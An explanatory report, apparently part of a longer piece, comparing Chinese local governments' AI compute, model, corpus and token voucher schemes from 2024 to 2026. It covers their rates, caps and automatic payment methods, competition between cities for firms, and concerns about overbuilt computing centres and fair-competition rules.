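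Zhuhai, across the Pearl River estuary from Shenzhen, published draft measures in March 2025 with rates almost identical to Shenzhen's. In July 2025 Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization announced compute, model and corpus vouchers worth 1 billion yuan in total.

In 2026 local governments began to name vouchers after tokens, the units of text by which AI companies bill for their models. Liu Liehong, head of the National Data Administration, gave the token its official Chinese name, 词元, in March, according to 虎嗅网's *Token成为地方政府招商新筹码* (2026). Chen (2026), in *South China's Guangdong launches first 'token loan'*, reported token vouchers worth 10 million yuan a year in Jiang'an, a district of Wuhan, and the same sum in Yangzhou, in Jiangsu province. Sichuan announced token vouchers in May. In September Hubei province decided to extend its compute vouchers to model and token services,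 每经网 reported. Jiangsu followed in October with a province-wide scheme, described in 紫牛新闻's *词元（Token）券来了！江苏印发支持人工智能创新发展有关实施方案* (2026).

Liaoning province launched an ordinary compute voucher, the older type, as recently as October 2026, Yicai reported. It covers up to 30% of a contract, to a maximum of 2 million yuan a year. Customers must spend at least 250,000 yuan a year to qualify, half of Shenzhen's minimum.

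The table gives the main terms and the date of each set of figures. Amounts are in yuan. A dash means the rules or reports give no figure.

| Scheme and date | Total budget | Share paid | Cap per applicant | What counts | Who may apply | How payment works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen, training voucher (rules since 2025) | 500 million a year | 50%, or 60% for new firms | 10 million a year | Training | Firms, universities, institutes | Provider claims after the work |
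| Shanghai, compute (July 2025) | 600 million | 30%, or up to 100% for a year with district money | – | Developing and using models | Organisations in Shanghai | Customer or provider claims |
| Shanghai, model (July 2025) | 300 million | 50% | 5 million | Model use | Organisations in Shanghai | Customer or provider claims |
| Shanghai, corpus (July 2025) | 100 million | 30% | 5 million | Data purchases | Organisations in Shanghai | Buyer claims |
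| Beijing, compute voucher (February 2026) | – | 10% to 50% | 300,000 to 30 million | Research, industrial and open-source projects, new models | Firms and new-type research institutes | Claim after use; automatic trial for open source |
| Beijing, compute innovation voucher (September 2026) | – | 25% | 200,000, or 500,000 in recognised incubators, a year | Training and inference | Small technology firms, start-up teams | Provider claims; experts review |
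| Hangzhou, compute (July 2024) | 250 million a year | 30%, or 20% on non-Chinese hardware | 8 million a year | Training, inference, applications | Firms | – |
| Binjiang district, Hangzhou (March 2026) | – | 60% | – | Model use on Alibaba Cloud | Listed firms | Automatic credit |
| Jiangsu, token (October 2026) | – | Up to 50% | 5 million | Training, inference, agents | Firms, universities, institutes, one-person companies | Customer claims from its city |
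| Jiangsu, corpus (October 2026) | – | Up to 50% | 1 million | Data purchases | Same as token voucher | – |
| Jiangsu, model (October 2026) | – | 30% of research spending | 1 million | Developing models | Owners of registered AI services | Ranked by score until the money runs out |
| Zhuhai, compute, DRAFT (March 2025) | 500 million | 50%, or 60% with a registered model or algorithm | 10 million a year | Computing bought on the city platform | Firms | Automatic |
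| Zhuhai, model, DRAFT (March 2025) | 300 million | 30% | 1 million a year | Model services bought on the city platform | Firms | – |
| Chengdu, compute (April 2026) | 100 million a year | – | 5 million | Computing | Firms | Automatic payment planned |

For an established firm with a training bill of 4 million yuan, Shenzhen offers up to 2 million, and a city in Jiangsu could match that. Shanghai's city budget would cover 1.2 million. Hangzhou would pay 1.2 million if the firm used Chinese hardware and 800,000 if it did not. Beijing's innovation voucher would pay at most 500,000.

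Shenzhen is much less generous than Shanghai or Binjiang to firms that only use models. On a bill of 1 million yuan, it pays up to 300,000 yuan. A firm with the same bill could receive 500,000 yuan in Shanghai and 600,000 yuan in Binjiang.

### Shanghai

Shanghai's 30% computing subsidy is only the city's share. For small, young firms, the city and its districts can together cover up to 100% of the cost of renting computing power for at most one year. The Shanghai Municipal Government's English summary, *Shanghai to expand AI application by subsidizing computing power, LLMs, and more* (2025), omits this joint support. The 80% figure that Tom's Hardware reported appears in neither the summary nor the full policy.

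The measures do not specify whether the sums are yearly. In March 2026, Securities Times (证券时报) reported that Shanghai was providing 1 billion yuan of compute vouchers a year. That equals the total for all three types of voucher, so the compute part is probably still 600 million yuan.

Shanghai accepts applications four times in 2026, under a notice from its economic commission dated 30 April. The commission now also calls the model voucher a "Token voucher". The commission's sample audit report lists Nvidia's A100 and H100 alongside Huawei's Ascend 910B, which suggests that applicants can claim for time on American or Chinese chips. Like Shenzhen, Shanghai supports Chinese hardware separately. Shanghai's support covers up to 10% of the cost of installing it.

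In August 2026 Shanghai's development and reform commission included all three vouchers in a plan to encourage private investment. Yicai reported that the city would extend their use to lower companies' costs, but gave no new budget or rates.

### Beijing

北京青年报 described Beijing's September 2026 issue of "compute innovation vouchers" as the first. The vouchers, from the city's science commission, were the first under that name, but the industry bureau had been subsidising computing for at least two years. The bureau's 2024 guide offered firms 20% of a contract, up to 2 million yuan a year each.

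In its August 2025 guide, the bureau turned to much larger customers, setting thresholds that few start-ups could have met. It kept the 20% rate but raised the cap to 30 million yuan. A project had to use at least 80 million yuan of computing, or 20 million if it was developing a general-purpose agent. A company running a model platform also had to process at least a trillion tokens a day and serve more than 500 firms.

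The bureau replaced this with four tracks in its guide of February 2026:

- Research institutes working on subjects such as robotics or AI for science can get 50%, up to 30 million yuan.
- Industrial projects with at least 20 million yuan of computing contracts can get 20%, up to 5 million.
- Open-source projects can get 20%, up to 1 million.
- Developers of newly registered models can get 10%, up to 300,000.

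The innovation voucher fills part of the gap below these. Small firms claim it online before they use the computing, while each batch lasts, and have up to a year to spend it. But a firm outside a recognised incubator reaches the 200,000-yuan cap with a bill of 800,000 yuan, so the voucher is little help with a large training run. Shenzhen would pay 400,000 yuan on the same bill.

Yizhuang, a development zone in south-east Beijing, is more generous. It budgets 100 million yuan a year for compute vouchers that cover 30% of a bill, up to 20 million per applicant, and another 100 million for model vouchers that cover 50%, up to 5 million. Chen reports the same two caps for a token package that "Beijing" issued on 5 August 2026. That package may therefore be Yizhuang's, in which case firms elsewhere in Beijing might not qualify.

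### The national vouchers

Shenzhen's plan for one-person companies, which Shenzhen Daily summarised in February 2026, also promises to help them apply for "National AI Vouchers (Computing Power Vouchers)". In July 2025, Shanghai had offered to recommend firms for a 国家智能券, or "national intelligence voucher". In October 2025, a draft for Beijing's sub-centre, the administrative district in the east of the capital, made a similar offer for "national-level compute vouchers".

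These are probably three names for one central government subsidy for renting computing power, for which local governments recommend firms. None of the three documents gives the subsidy's budget, rate or responsible ministry, so a firm cannot work out from them how much it might receive.

Beijing's industry bureau caps combined national, city and district subsidies at 50% of the computing cost. Shenzhen has a similar limit on public subsidies, so a national voucher could reduce what the city pays rather than add to a firm's total subsidy.

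### From training models to using them

Daily token use in China rose from 100 billion in early 2024 to more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to People's Daily figures cited by Chen. Much of the spending behind that growth comes from companies that build products on somebody else's model and don't pay for training. 虎嗅网 complains that these companies spend mainly on tokens, but many cities still give them compute vouchers they can't use.

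Jiangsu's token voucher covers training, inference and agents under one set of rules. The Guangzhou district of Haizhu pays up to half of a registered developer's inference or training costs, capped at 1.5 million yuan a year. Local governments have not all moved in the same order, though, as Hangzhou already covered inference in July 2024.

Shenzhen moved partly in the opposite direction when it took model use out of the training voucher and gave model use a lower rate. Its yearly ceiling for training is five times its ceiling for model use. In Shanghai, the compute budget is only twice the model budget, and firms can use compute vouchers to run models as well as train them. Shenzhen's approach suits a city that wants companies to develop their own models, but it gives less help to the larger number of companies that could use existing ones.

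Despite the shared name, Jiangsu's model voucher goes to developers, as a share of their research spending, whereas Shenzhen's goes to customers. Jiangsu's corpus programme also covers robot data. 新华日报 reported that the province would pay up to 30% of the value of such data traded or registered on its exchange, to a maximum of 2 million yuan per applicant.

Tokens are also an awkward unit for a subsidy because their value varies between models and China has no national standard for comparing them. 虎嗅网 describes an entrepreneur in Wuhan who bought a coffee and received 200,000 free tokens, worth between $0.50 and $1.50. Jiangsu avoids much of this problem by paying a share of the bill after discounts and rebates, so a company gains nothing by choosing a model that uses more tokens for the same price.

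### From claims to automatic payment

Several cities want to pay firms without making them apply, which officials call 免申即享. Binjiang has gone furthest. Its departments connected their systems to Alibaba Cloud, and a listed firm that uses models in the "Token zone" there receives 60% of the cost as credit in its cloud account. The firm can spend the credit on more computing but cannot withdraw it as cash.

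Binjiang announced the policy in March 2026, but the software company 深入云境 did not receive its first automatic credit until October, 杭州日报 reported. The credit was a little over 20,000 yuan, and the company spends tens of thousands of yuan on computing every month.

Beijing is trying a similar method for open-source projects. A developer publishes its project on an approved cloud, computing or open-source platform, and a city agency chooses which projects to support. The platform then submits the contracts and usage records, and the industry bureau pays the developer, who doesn't have to fill in a claim form.

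In March 2026, Shanghai officials advertised vouchers that firms would not have to apply for. Under the April notice, however, a firm must still apply unless its computing provider, its model provider or the operator of one of the city's "AI towns" applies for it. A firm that applies for itself needs an audit report and detailed logs. The commission's sample form covers 128 chips rented for 90 days and lists the start and end of every training job to the second.

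Shenzhen does not pay any of its three vouchers automatically. The training voucher comes closest to automatic payment for the customer, because the provider makes the final claim.

Applications and audits make fraud harder. 虎嗅网 warns that firms may inflate their token use to collect subsidies. With automatic payment, the city relies on records from a cloud company that earns more when use rises. Automatic payment also works best with a few connected platforms, which limits customers' choice. The founders in Binjiang had to ask the district for a wider range of models.

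### Cities competing by subsidy

启湾智创, an AI video software start-up with a core team of eight, moved from Shanghai to Binjiang in August 2026. Computing accounts for almost 90% of its running costs. Its co-founder Pan Yuanbin told 杭州日报 that the team had looked at other cities and found Binjiang's compute support the most considerate towards small companies. With the 60% subsidy, the company pays 400,000 yuan for 1 million yuan of experiments.

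Shanghai's offer was at least comparable on paper, covering half the cost of model use and giving some young firms up to a year's free computing. If the subsidy drew the company away, the ease of getting it may have mattered more than the rate. Pan also praised the district's cluster of AI media companies and its potential customers, so the company might have moved without the money. Hangzhou gained a company that Shanghai lost, so the country benefits only from what the company does with cheaper computing that it would not have done otherwise.

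Wang Peng, an economist at the China Institute of Nuclear Industry Strategy, defended local experiments to Chen. He argued that having different policies in different regions gives others models to copy, helps regions specialise and avoids redundant investment. There is some evidence of copying, since automatic payment has appeared in one city's plans after another. Specialisation is harder to see in the vouchers, because Zhuhai drafted nearly the same rates as Shenzhen and most of the larger schemes target the same AI developers.

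The Foreign Policy Research Institute compares the vouchers to earlier policies for steel, solar panels, batteries and electric cars, in which provinces and cities used heavy subsidies to build up local companies. It considers the method fast and effective but warns that poorer cities may struggle to keep funding it. 虎嗅网 is also concerned about funding and proposes reducing subsidies in steps over three to five years. It also objects to conditions that shut out small teams. Jiang'an, for example, requires at least 5 million yuan of revenue in the previous year or 20 staff. The start-up that moved to Binjiang had a core team of eight and might not have qualified in Jiang'an.

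Computing centres have drawn sharper criticism. On 25 November 2026 the Communist Party newspaper Study Times warned local governments against rushing to build them. In an editorial the next day, Yicai blamed distorted incentives, arguing that because a new centre adds to a city's tax revenue and economic output, local state companies borrow to build one as if its income were as predictable as a utility's. They buy chips without studying demand and can end up with machines nobody wants. A year earlier, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology had found large differences in how fully AI computing centres were used, and singled out those led by local governments or state-owned platforms.

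Vouchers that customers must spend locally can prolong this overbuilding, though vouchers did not cause it. Hangzhou pays only for computing from centres in its own plan or from partners in its matching scheme, and Zhuhai's draft requires firms to buy through the city's platform. Such conditions can send customers to a centre that would otherwise have to cut its prices or close. Shenzhen's looser rules on providers leave more room for competition. 虎嗅网 proposes a national platform where firms could redeem vouchers across regions.

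China's Fair Competition Review Regulations, in force since August 2024, bar local governments from giving selective subsidies to particular businesses, or keeping goods and services from other regions out of their markets, unless national law or the State Council allows it. A voucher open to every firm that meets published criteria is fairly easy to defend under these rules, but one that firms can spend only with chosen local providers is harder to defend, because it also favours those providers over competitors from other regions.
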